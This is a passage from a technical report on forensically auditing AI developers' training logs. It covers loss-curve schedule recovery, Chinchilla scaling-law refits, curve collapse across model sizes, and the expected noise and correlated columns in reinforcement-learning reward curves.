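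The gap at the end is 0.030, not much more than the law's worst error of about 0.02, so an auditor who compared only the final losses could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

### Recovering the schedule from a curve

In the forward version of the audit, the auditor uses a law fitted on genuine runs of a similar model to predict the loss curve from the declared schedule, then checks whether the submitted curve differs from the prediction by more than the law's usual error. In the backward version, the auditor searches for the schedule whose predicted curve best matches the submitted one and compares that schedule with the declared one.

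The backward search is more realistic if it assumes a standard schedule shape and looks for when the decay began, how it proceeded and how low it went. If every step's learning rate were a separate unknown, far too many schedules would fit. The timing should be fairly easy to recover. In the example, starting the decay at step 18,000 instead of 20,000 would lower the loss at step 20,000 from 2.838 to 2.803. Luo and colleagues already search over whole schedules for the one with the lowest predicted final loss, and similar software could search for the schedule that best matches a curve. Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind of recovery.

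Luo and colleagues mostly predict held-out loss, which is much smoother than training loss. Each batch in their runs had 128 sequences. If loss varied as much between sequences as it did in K2-Horizon's flagship run, the training loss at a single step would scatter by about 0.07, nearly as much as the largest gap in the table. Averaging over 500 steps would reduce the scatter to about 0.003.

Fitting all seven parameters to the submitted curve, instead of to genuine runs, would let many forgeries through. For example, a forger could submit the cosine curve from the table and declare the constant-then-decay schedule. Setting $B = 0$, $L_0 = 1.275$, $A = 1.9$ and $\alpha = 0.14$ reproduces all four of the curve's values to within about 0.002. The fit would look excellent, and only the parameter values would be suspicious. In the three published fits, $L_0$ was between 2.52 and 3.17, $\alpha$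 between 0.42 and 0.53, and $B$ between 446 and 614. A value of zero for $B$ would mean that lowering the learning rate does not reduce noise at all.

The auditor must therefore get the law's coefficients from other runs, and they may not carry over to a different training setup. Luo and colleagues found that the coefficients depend on the batch size and that the law becomes less accurate at higher peak rates. Their largest test runs had about a billion parameters, although the formula also fitted the published curve of a 7-billion-parameter model. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) reports similar success with a different formula, which was fitted to one stepped schedule and then predicted a constant-then-decay run, in models from 100 million to 1 billion parameters. In that test too, the fit and the prediction used the same model. An auditor of a frontier run would need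 genuine runs from the same developer or have to accept much wider error margins.

A change in the data can also look like a change in the schedule. The OPEN-1B training loss rose by 0.10, more than any gap in the table, because the mix of text changed. The auditor should therefore use the loss on a fixed held-out set if the developer logged one.

A forger who generates the curve from the law will pass this test, so it is mainly useful for detecting curves that someone drew by hand or copied from another run.

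### Different settings that give the same curve

Even a perfect fit may not identify the learning rate, because other settings can have the same effect. Wang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training*, varied the learning rate and batch size in language models with up to 300 million parameters. Runs with the same ratio of batch size to learning rate had nearly the same loss at the same summed learning rate. Their theory implies that one can infer this ratio from the loss, but not the two settings separately.

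For example, a developer could make the batch ten times larger instead of cutting the learning rate to a tenth. Each step would use ten times as many tokens and add ten times as much to the summed learning rate as a step at the lower rate. The two curves would nearly coincide when plotted against tokens, but the run with the lower rate would need ten times as many steps. The auditor can tell them apart by counting steps, or from the step-to-step scatter, which should be about 68% smaller with the larger batch. Wang and colleagues used plain gradient descent, so this substitution may work differently with Adam.

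The size of the weights is another confounder. If all the weights in a layer are twice as large, the same update changes their direction half as much. Liu and colleagues define the effective learning rate as the learning rate divided by the norm of the weights. They trained with learning rates that rose steadily, fell steadily or oscillated, and adjusted the norm at every step so that the effective rate matched that of a run with a constant phase and a final decay. The loss curves nearly matched too, so a rising learning rate can produce almost the same curve as a falling one.

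Few developers would control the weights like this in practice, but many use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Liu and colleagues took a run without weight decay and, by changing only its learning rate, matched the curve of a run with weight decay to within 0.0048. A developer could therefore misreport both the weight decay and the learning rate and still have a plausible curve.

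Logging the norm of the weights would solve most of this problem, because the auditor could then test the effective rate. It should also help the formulas carry over between training methods. When Liu and colleagues applied a fitted law to runs that held the norm fixed, the error was 12.9 times larger with the ordinary rate than with the effective rate. *Puro-2B* (2026) likewise uses the effective rate of one group of weights in the multi-power law, as a diagnostic for its own schedule.

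### Data changes, longer contexts and optimizer resets

Large runs often consist of several phases, and the boundaries between them can show in the loss curve. The K2-Horizon team changed its flagship's data mixture after 210,000 steps. It kept the weights, discarded the optimizer's state, restarted the step counter and raised the learning rate from near zero to its old peak over 1,000 steps. The loss averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps before the boundary and 1.10 over the first 100 steps after it. It fell to 1.01 by step 50,000 of the new phase and to 0.98 at the end.

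The jump of 0.22 is about 18 times the usual step-to-step fluctuation, and the schedule is very unlikely to explain it. The learning rate was below a tenth of its peak during those first 100 steps, which should reduce the noise. The new mixture had more web text, which was probably harder for the model to predict. The direct effect of resetting the optimizer should be brief, because Adam's running average of squared gradients covered only about the last 20 steps in this run.

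The flagship later trained on increasingly long texts, and its loss dropped from 0.65 to 0.51 when the context length rose from about 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. The learning rate was $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$ before and after the change, apart from a 300-step warmup. Models can often predict text better when they have more preceding text, but the data could also have changed between stages, so the log alone cannot show how much each contributed.

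An auditor can check that such jumps occur where the developer declared a change. To check their size, the auditor could measure the loss of the last checkpoint before the change on the new data, which should match the first loss value after the change. The size is harder to check without that checkpoint.

These boundaries are also a good place to hide a cut. In the 400-million-parameter example, removing 5,000 steps from the constant phase at step 12,000 would make the loss fall by 0.059 at once, which the auditor could see in a smoothed curve. If the developer declared a new data mixture at the same step, the auditor would expect a jump but would not know how large it should be.

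### Runs that never lower the rate

All these tests work best when the learning rate changes a lot, but in some frontier runs it barely changes during pre-training. After warmup, five of the six K2-Horizon models kept their peak rate until pre-training ended, and only the smallest followed a cosine schedule.

With a constant rate, the correction term in the multi-power law is zero. The summed learning rate after $t$ steps is $\eta(t + W/2)$, where $W$ is the length of the warmup, so the law becomes

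$$L(t) = L_0 + A\,\eta^{-\alpha}\,(t + W/2)^{-\alpha}.$$

The learning rate appears only in the product $A\eta^{-\alpha}$, so the auditor can't tell a high rate from a low one without an independent value for $A$. The curve can still reveal an undeclared decay. If a forger declared a constant rate but added the familiar final drop out of habit, the curve would contradict the declaration.

The K2 team did get the benefit of a decay without leaving a trace in the pre-training log. For the flagship, they averaged the weights of four checkpoints from the last 4,500 steps, which cancels some of the jitter without further training. The next stage started from this average, returned the learning rate to its peak and then lowered it to a tenth of that over most of the stage's 32,500 steps, while the loss fell from 0.81 to 0.65. This is the flagship's only long decay before post-training, and it covers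 only about 6% of the steps up to that point. The stage also used new data and longer texts, so an auditor could not rely on parameters fitted to the pre-training curve.

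## Agreement with scaling laws and with related runs

The schedule formulas predict a loss curve only after someone has fitted them to genuine runs of a similar model. A scaling law predicts just the final loss, but does so from only the model's size and the amount of training data. No single scaling law holds for all developers, so an auditor can't use one formula to check every reported final loss. Comparing the shape of a curve with the shapes of related runs is usually more informative.

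### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind, where Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models for a 2022 paper. For a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, they proposed

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is a floor that remains even with unlimited resources, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the cost of having a finite model, and the third is the cost of having finite data. The paper gives $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. The team also trained a large model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula predicts

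$$1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94 \text{ nats}.$$

These constants are now mostly of historical interest. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the same formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* and got quite different values. They also found more precise versions of the 2022 constants in comments in the 2022 paper's source files. The table gives the prediction for Chinchilla from each set of constants.

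| Constants | Floor | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022, as printed | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 2022, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
| 2024 re-fit | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The predictions differ by up to 0.05 nats, which can correspond to a large difference in compute. With the 2024 constants, halving both the parameters and the tokens cuts the compute to a quarter and raises the predicted loss by only 0.044 nats. An auditor who picked the wrong fit could therefore misjudge the compute by more than a factor of four, even if the developer had used the same data and methods as Hoffmann and colleagues.

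### An error found in a published figure

The re-fit is also a useful precedent for forensic work. Hoffmann and colleagues had plotted the results of their individual runs but had not released the data. Besiroglu and colleagues converted the figure to a format that stores each point's coordinates and colour as text, and read off the numbers. Each point's position gave the model's size and training compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and left out five outliers with very little data for their size.

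The published formula did not fit these points well. It also implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla used 20, as the paper's other two methods recommended. The strangest feature was the narrow confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that determines how the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues got an interval about 50 times as wide from their 240 points. They calculated that an interval as narrow as the published one would take about 600,000 training runs, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

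The same kind of clue, a result far too precise for the amount of data, led Simonsohn to Sanna and Smeesters, but here the cause was a mistake. The fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, so it stopped before it reached the best fit. It also stopped early on each refit to a random resample of the data, so the answers barely moved and the uncertainty looked tiny. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed this. Rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 added further error, inflating the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens.

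Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, repeated the check with software that reads vector figures automatically. They decoded 115 points from a Chinchilla figure and got an interval 0.045 wide, more than forty times the published width. They reproduced the narrow interval by starting every refit from the original solution, a common shortcut. This explanation differs slightly from the original team's and also involves no misconduct. Sun and Xiao recommend treating anything their software finds as a candidate for human review, never as an accusation.

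The same software could help with loss curves that a developer has published only as a figure. Matplotlib, a common plotting library, writes the points of a line into a PDF with six decimals. Uncertainty about the axes limits the recovered values to three or four significant figures, but that error only shifts and stretches the whole curve, leaving the pattern of the noise intact. An auditor could therefore still check whether two published curves share the same noise. This works only if the developer plotted every step and saved the figure as vector graphics rather than pixels.

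### Why a final loss is hard to judge from outside

The floor in the formula belongs to one dataset and one way of splitting text into tokens. The flagship of *K2-Horizon* had a loss of 0.88 at the end of its first phase, less than half of the re-fitted floor of 1.82. An auditor who took that floor literally would reject a genuine log. The OPEN-1B run misses in the other direction. Its loss after 300 billion tokens was 2.56, and the re-fitted formula gives 2.25 for that size and amount of data. (Its learning rate still had some way to fall, but this probably explains less than 0.1 of the gap.)

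The tokenizer affects the loss because the loss is an average per token. The smallest K2-Horizon model has a vocabulary of about 64,000 tokens and the others have about 250,000, so its tokenizer splits the same text into more tokens. If it produces 25% more tokens and two models predict the whole text equally well, the model with the larger vocabulary could have a loss of 2.00 nats per token and the smallest model 1.60. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but an auditor would need the text or the tokenizer to do so.

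AI companies have the same trouble comparing their own models. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pre-training losses since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's curve. According to a Japanese news site's summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), only the slopes of the two curves are comparable because each company measures loss on its own code. Kaplan also objects that developers can change the measured loss through the training setup or the evaluation format. Under a limit like Pachocki's, a developer whose model was too good would want to report a higher loss, and could do so by choosing an awkward format, without falsifying any values.

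An auditor can't easily check a model's loss against its abilities, because later training improves abilities without changing the pre-training loss. oaoage reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149).

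### Better algorithms look like more compute

Even with the same text and tokenizer, the right constants change over time as developers find better architectures, optimizers and data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score $C$ and related it to training compute $F$:

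$$C = k \ln F + b.$$

Here $k$ is the benefit of extra compute and $b$ is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of $k$ is 0.168, averaged over three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. Among frontier models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$ each year.

The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because $k$ differs between the families. Results across the three families range from no improvement to a factor of 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses another method and gets 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025, compared with about 3 in an older study covering 2012 to 2023. Much of the recent progress came from post-training, so the factor for pre-training loss alone may well be lower than 6.

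Suppose, though, that a developer trains a Chinchilla-sized model with a recipe six times as efficient. A common approximation, $6ND$, puts the training compute at $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations, below the limit of $10^{24}$ in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The loss would be about 1.93 instead of 1.97. An auditor who still used the old constants would infer that the developer had used $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations and broken the treaty. Even a threefold gain would put the inferred compute over the limit. Conversely, a developer that had used six times its declared compute could hide this by crediting the low loss to a secret improvement in its methods.

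Kaplan's article suggests that outsiders already make this mistake. Public estimates of the compute used for Claude models had typically been too high. Anthropic used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. The article attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The post argues that such efficient training is bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute.

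A developer's own smaller runs are a better basis for judging a large run than someone else's scaling law, because they share the large run's tokenizer, data and recipe. The auditor can fit a line through the smaller runs' final losses and check whether the large run's final loss falls on it. This still tests only one number, and a forger who has the smaller runs can calculate the right value.

### Loss curves that collapse

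Related runs also constrain the rest of the curve. Qiu and colleagues trained families of models of different sizes and rescaled each loss curve so that both its length and its final height were 1:

$$\ell(x) = \frac{L(xT) - E}{L(T) - E}.$$

$T$ is the total number of steps, $x$ is the fraction completed, and $E$ is the floor, estimated from the family's own scaling law. The original curves covered different ranges of compute and loss, but after rescaling they lay almost exactly on top of one another, which is called collapse.

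For a constant learning rate, collapse follows from the Chinchilla formula. Any point on such a curve is also the end of a shorter run, so the loss after a fraction $x$ of the data is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{(xD)^\beta}.$$

Now suppose that the developer has chosen $N$ and $D$ to get the lowest loss for the compute. Since compute is proportional to $ND$, making the model 1% larger means using 1% less data. This lowers the size term by $\alpha$ percent and raises the data term by $\beta$ percent. At the best choice the two effects cancel:

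$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^\alpha} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^\beta}.$$

The data term at the end of training is therefore always $r = \alpha/\beta$ times the size term, whatever the size of the model. Writing $S$ for the size term,

$$\ell(x) = \frac{S + rS\,x^{-\beta}}{S + rS} = \frac{1 + r\,x^{-\beta}}{1 + r}.$$

$S$ cancels, so the curve no longer depends on model size. If both exponents are 0.35, which is close to the re-fitted values, then $r = 1$. For every model in the family, the reducible loss (the part above the floor) should then be 62% above its final value after a tenth of training and 14% above it at the halfway point.

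When the learning rate changes, the curves no longer follow this formula, but they still collapse if every model follows the same schedule relative to the length of its run. Qiu and colleagues explain this with their noise model. They found that gradient noise divided by reducible loss was nearly the same for all model sizes at a given fraction of training, so a change in the learning rate deforms every normalized curve in the same way.

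### Agreement below the noise floor

To measure how well the curves agree, Qiu and colleagues calculated the relative spread of the normalized curves across all sizes and seeds. They compared it with a noise floor, the relative spread of a single model's reducible loss. With a constant learning rate, the two spreads were about equal for most of training. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the normalized curves of different models differed by less than the noise floor, in some cases for the whole second half of training.

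Curves from models of different sizes can agree better than curves from repeated runs of the same model, because dividing each curve by its final value cancels the noise accumulated before any given point and leaves only the noise added between that point and the end of training. A low learning rate adds little noise, so the curves agree best while the learning rate decays.

The shape of a loss curve is a more sensitive test than its final loss. In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues used the same learning rate for small networks of every width instead of adjusting it to the width. The final losses of the smaller networks hardly changed, but their normalized curves no longer matched. In another, they increased the amount of data slightly too fast as model size grew, and the curves clearly separated even though the final losses were only a little worse.

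These experiments used only very small models on simple tasks such as predicting chess moves. An auditor would also have to know the loss floor, $E$, quite accurately. The 2022 and 2024 estimates of $E$ differ by 0.12, which is most of Chinchilla's reducible loss of 0.16 in the re-fitted formula.

### Larger models and a fault in training

Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, confirmed the effect in language models. They trained the Celerity family, which ranges from 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, and found that the loss curves collapsed onto one another when each was divided by its final loss. Subtracting a floor $E$ first did not help, and they leave the explanation to future work. An auditor therefore doesn't need to estimate $E$, but leaving the floor in also makes differences between curves look smaller.

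They found that three settings control the shape of a normalized curve: the learning-rate schedule, the number of training tokens per parameter, and what they call the AdamW timescale. The last of these comes from weight decay. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, each step shrinks the weights by a factor of $1 - \eta\lambda$, so an old update fades over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. The timescale expresses this as a fraction of the run:

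$$\tau = \frac{1}{\eta\lambda T}.$$

In a model with 610 million parameters, runs with the same $\tau$ had very similar curves when only one of the learning rate, weight decay or batch size was varied, whichever it was. When runs at different sizes matched in all three controls, their curves collapsed onto a single curve.

An auditor could use this to check whether a run used the declared amount of data. Bergsma and colleagues derive a version of the formula for runs that use more data than is optimal. If the optimum is 20 tokens per parameter and the learning rate is constant, a run with 234 tokens per parameter should be 37% above its final reducible loss after a tenth of training, while a run at the optimum should be 62% above. A log of one kind of run would therefore look wrong when compared with honest runs of the other kind.

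Collapse helped the team find a fault in the training of the 1.8-billion-parameter Celerity model. The smoothed loss rose suddenly only after 90% of training, but a comparison with the normalized curve of the 500-million-parameter model showed that the run had begun to diverge at around 60%, when the job restarted on a different allocation of hardware. The team tried different batch sizes and traced the problem to a numerical error in the loss code that occurred only when the hardware processed the batch in pieces of certain sizes. After they fixed the code and restarted from before the divergence, the run followed the smaller model's curve closely.

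This is encouraging for an auditor because the test detected a deviation that was invisible in the raw curve and showed when it began. But the faulty log was genuine, so if the developer had submitted it without noticing the error, a collapse test would have flagged an honest run. The date of the divergence would at least have pointed to the restart as a possible explanation.

### Honest families that do not collapse

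Genuine curves can fail the test, as those of the Llama 2 models do. Meta trained every size on about two trillion tokens, which is roughly 290 tokens per parameter for the 7-billion-parameter model and 29 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The timescale $\tau$ also varied. Bergsma and colleagues plotted the normalized curves and found that they do not collapse. Many developers train all their models on the same data because it is already available and small models benefit from more of it. An auditor should therefore compare the declared settings first and apply the test only if they match.

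Smaller deviations occur even in families designed to collapse. The Celerity runs with 20 tokens per parameter differed slightly at the start, which the team attributes to warmups that took up different fractions of training. At 234 tokens per parameter, the larger models departed from the shared curve late in training because their loss improved more on the training data than on held-out text. Their held-out losses still followed the shared curve, so an auditor would do better to use those if the log contains them. Loss spikes can also move a run off the curve for a long time. Bergsma and colleagues did not test runs that repeat their data several times or change the data mixture partway through, as many large runs do.

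*K2-Horizon* contains the largest published test. The team took the four models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, divided each model's loss by its median over the last 1% of steps, and found that the curves followed nearly the same path. The models range from 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, and one is sparse, meaning it uses only a small part of its weights for each token.

By the strict conditions, these curves should not have collapsed. The 32B model was trained on about 680 tokens per active parameter with $\tau$ at about 0.10, and the 3.7B model on about 5,800 with $\tau$ at about 0.04. The team did scale $\tau$ with the amount of data per parameter, following a fixed rule, which may be enough for approximate agreement. The comparison may also have been too easy, because with so much data the curves are nearly flat for most of the run. The formula for overtrained models puts the 32B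 model 6% above its final reducible loss at the halfway point and the 3.7B model 3% above, a gap that would be hard to see in a plot of unsmoothed losses. These curves are therefore weaker evidence for collapse than Celerity's, although someone could use the public logs to measure the agreement properly.

Comparing the shapes of normalized loss curves does not test their height, because the normalization sets every final loss to 1. A forger could therefore pass the shape check by rescaling the curve of a genuine small run. To test the height, the auditor needs the scaling law for the same model family. Both checks depend on smaller runs, which the same developer might also have falsified.

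The most important run may have no sister runs. The K2-Horizon flagship used a different data mixture from the four models that collapsed, and changed it partway through. If the developer shares its data and settings, the auditor could train a small reference model instead. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, a model a tenth of the size needs a tenth of the data and so 1% of the compute. Bergsma and colleagues fitted a formula to the curves of 111-million-parameter models, and it closely predicted the shape of the curve for a 3.3-billion-parameter run that took about 1,000 times the compute.

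A reference from a different developer might also work, but less precisely. When Bergsma and colleagues compared Celerity with their own earlier models, which had a different architecture, vocabulary and data mixture, the curves still collapsed loosely. To test for forgery, the auditor would need to know how far genuine curves deviate from such a reference, and nobody seems to have measured this across developers.

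## Noise and shape in reinforcement-learning reward curves

An auditor can calculate the expected noise more easily for a reward curve than for a loss curve, because the calculation needs little more than the number of attempts per step. The rest of the analysis is harder, because reward curves have less predictable shapes and usually far fewer steps.

### How a reward value arises

In each training step, the model attempts each task in a batch several times, and the log records the average score. The attempts at one task form a group. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and its variants, the update makes an attempt more likely if it scored above its group's average and less likely if it scored below. A group in which every attempt got the same score therefore provides no learning signal.

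The number of problems in a training step, and the number of attempts at each, vary a lot. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) mostly used 48 maths problems per step, with 16 attempts at each. For its flagship, the *K2-Horizon* team trained a separate expert model for each of five domains. At each step, the instruction-following expert made 8 attempts at each of 128 tasks, while the tool-use expert made 128 attempts at each of 16.

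### How much a reward should scatter

If a step has $n$ independent attempts that each pass with probability $p$, the average score has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a pass rate of 0.4 and 512 attempts, the binomial standard error of the mean reward is $\sqrt{0.24/512} \approx 0.022$. The runs in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) used 512 attempts per step and pass/fail scoring. If a failure scores −1 instead of 0, as in Khatri and colleagues' runs, the standard error doubles.

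But attempts at the same task are not independent draws from the whole task set, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a step has $M$ tasks with $G$ attempts each, and the pass rates of individual tasks have a mean of $p$ and a standard deviation of $\tau$. The average then varies both with the luck of the attempts and with which tasks the software happened to draw:

$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{p(1-p)-\tau^2}{MG} = \frac{p(1-p) + (G-1)\,\tau^2}{MG}.$$

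The table applies this to 512 attempts divided into 64 tasks with 8 attempts each, at an average pass rate of 0.4.

| Spread of pass rates between tasks ($\tau$) | Scatter of the logged reward |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (all tasks equally hard) | 0.022 |
| 0.20 | 0.032 |
| 0.35 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 (each task always or never solved) | 0.061 |

Real task sets seem to be near the lower end of this table. Bay and Yearick (2026) note in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that a group is unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. If every task had a pass rate of 0.4, fewer than 2% of groups of eight would be unanimous. In Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems with measured solve rates, 44% are. If pass rates follow a beta distribution with a mean of 0.4, matching that percentage requires a $\tau$ of about 0.35, so the scatter would be about twice the simple estimate.

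The effect is larger when a step has few tasks. With the tool-use expert's 16 tasks and a $\tau$ of 0.35, the reward would scatter by about 0.09. The simple formula, which treats the 2,048 attempts as independent, gives 0.011, so a forger who used it would make the curve eight times too smooth.

### Curves that are too smooth

For pass/fail rewards on freshly drawn tasks, the simple formula gives the minimum scatter, because differences between tasks can only add to it. An auditor can estimate the actual scatter to within about 6% from the differences between neighbouring values in a 200-step log, so a scatter of 0.01 would need an explanation if the minimum were 0.022.

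The most likely explanation is that the rewards were averaged before logging. A five-step running average would cut the noise from 0.022 to about 0.010, and the K2 team drew such an average over the raw values in its figures. This kind of averaging is detectable because neighbouring averages share four of their five steps, so their residuals should have a correlation of 0.8, falling to zero five steps apart. Independent noise added to a smooth line would show no such correlation.

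Partial credit also lowers the minimum noise, since scores between 0 and 1 vary less than pass/fail scores with the same mean. The K2 tool-use and knowledge-work experts had graded rewards like this, so an auditor would need to know how their scores were distributed. If every evaluation uses the same tasks, the $\tau^2/M$ term disappears. In *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), for example, there are 168 fixed test tasks with four attempts at each, and chance in the attempts shifts the average score by only about half a percentage point.

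A curve that is too noisy is weaker evidence of fabrication, because the auditor rarely knows $\tau$. If the log records the share of unanimous groups, the auditor can use it to estimate $\tau$ and check the estimate against the curve's scatter.

### The saturating curve

Reward usually rises quickly at first and then levels off. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments to describe this shape, and fitted the formula

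$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $R_C$ is the reward after compute $C$, $R_0$ is the starting reward and $A$ is the ceiling. The run achieves half of its total gain at $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steep the rise is. They fitted it to the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, which they measured every 100 steps, and mostly left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours.

Their longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A fit to the first half predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and a fit to the whole run gave 0.655. Across three repeated runs of a smaller experiment, the fitted ceiling varied by up to 0.015, so they suggest an error margin of 0.02.

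This is accurate, but little improvement remained to predict in the second half of the run. The fitted values ($C_{\text{mid}} = 10{,}909$ and $B = 1.70$) imply that the model had made 93% of its eventual gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% by 100,000. The remaining rise was at most 0.03, not much more than the error margin.

Later research found the saturating formula less dependable. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted it to 200 steps of training and extended the runs to 350. They also tried a simpler formula in which the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Both formulas predicted maths scores well at up to about twice the compute, but their predictions for coding and planning were less reliable. The simpler formula did better for a model trained only on maths, and the saturating one for a model trained on maths and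 code, so an auditor would not have known in advance which to use.

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on two computer games. They could reliably extrapolate a rating based on how often one agent outscored another, but not the average game score. They argue that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary environments.

Many runs are also too short to show the whole curve. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the logarithmic formula because the saturating one needs a run long enough to show both the midpoint and the plateau. The K2 search expert's reward was flat after step 20 of 40, but the team also cut the learning rate to a tenth of its previous value at that point. An auditor who fitted a ceiling to that curve could mistake an effect of the learning-rate schedule for the model's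 limit.

As with the loss formulas, a good fit is weak evidence that a reward curve is genuine, because a forger can generate a curve that fits. A poor fit is not much stronger evidence of forgery, because several of the training recipes that Khatri and colleagues tested became unstable, and performance then fell.

### Quantities that move together

A reinforcement-learning log usually has many columns besides the reward, and some of them constrain it. The table shows how three of the K2 experts changed during training. A turn is one exchange between the model and its environment, and an invalid call is one that the software cannot read or that names a nonexistent tool.

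| | Knowledge work | Tool use | Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | 69.3% → 80.3% | 47.3% → 53.0% | 55.4% → 61.8% |
| Tokens per attempt | 27,100 → 35,900 | 10,700 → 18,300 | 53,700 → 62,000 |
| Turns per attempt | 20.0 → 14.1 | 13.4 → 19.3 | – |
| Attempts with an invalid call | 32.2% → 0.10% | almost none | 28.6% → 0.73% |

For the knowledge-work expert, we can check the rewards fairly exactly against the rate of invalid tool calls. The table lists rewards before penalties, but the training software subtracted penalties for bad tool calls, which the settings list as 0.3 and 0.05. At the start, 32.2% of attempts had an invalid call. If each of those lost 0.3, the average penalty would be $0.322 \times 0.3$, or 9.7 percentage points. The reward after penalties started at 58.9%, 10.4 points below the reward before them. A separate penalty for repeated calls could explain the remaining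 0.7 points. By the end, invalid calls had almost disappeared and the gap between the two rewards was 0.1 points. A forger who invented the two reward columns separately would probably fail to make the gap match the rate of invalid calls.

Response length is less useful because it can rise or fall during training. Longer reasoning often helps a model solve harder tasks, and all three K2 experts produced longer attempts. But tools supplied 84% of the text in a search attempt, so most of that growth was in retrieved documents. In *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), responses became significantly shorter as the model learned to use tools.

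Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It usually falls, because training moves probability towards answers that scored well. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reviews experiments in which reward $R$ and entropy $H$ followed

$$R \approx b - a\,e^{H},$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ fitted to the run. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives the same form from theory, using several approximations. However, Khatri and colleagues compared two runs with different batch sizes and found nearly identical entropy at each step, although one model performed much better. The constants therefore don't carry over even between similar runs.

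Entropy can fall without the reward rising, so falling entropy does not confirm a reported rise in reward. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that entropy fell in several models trained on random rewards, under a common setting of the algorithm. With coin-flip rewards, as in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the average reward stays near 0.5 however much the model changes.

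The distance from the starting model has a firmer link to the reward. Developers usually measure it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which is the average of $\ln(\pi_t/\pi_0)$ over the current model's responses, where $\pi_t$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities that the current and starting models give to a whole response. $D$ is zero at the start. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a standard inequality gives

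$$|R_t - R_0| \le \sqrt{D/2}$$

for the expected rewards of the two models on the same tasks. A rise from 0.4 to 0.6 thus requires a $D$ of at least 0.08 nats per response. But in a response of 10,000 tokens, that is only 0.000008 nats per token, so almost any real training would satisfy it. The check would expose a distance column that stayed at zero and not much else.

Held-out scores should normally rise with the reward, but not by a predictable amount. The knowledge-work expert gained 11.0 points in training reward and 13.6 on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. The search expert gained 6.4 points in reward and 3.3 on the browsing benchmark BrowseComp. Accuracy can also fall while the reward rises, as it did over 1,302 steps in a run mentioned in *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026). An auditor who expected the two to rise together could mistake that log for a forgery.

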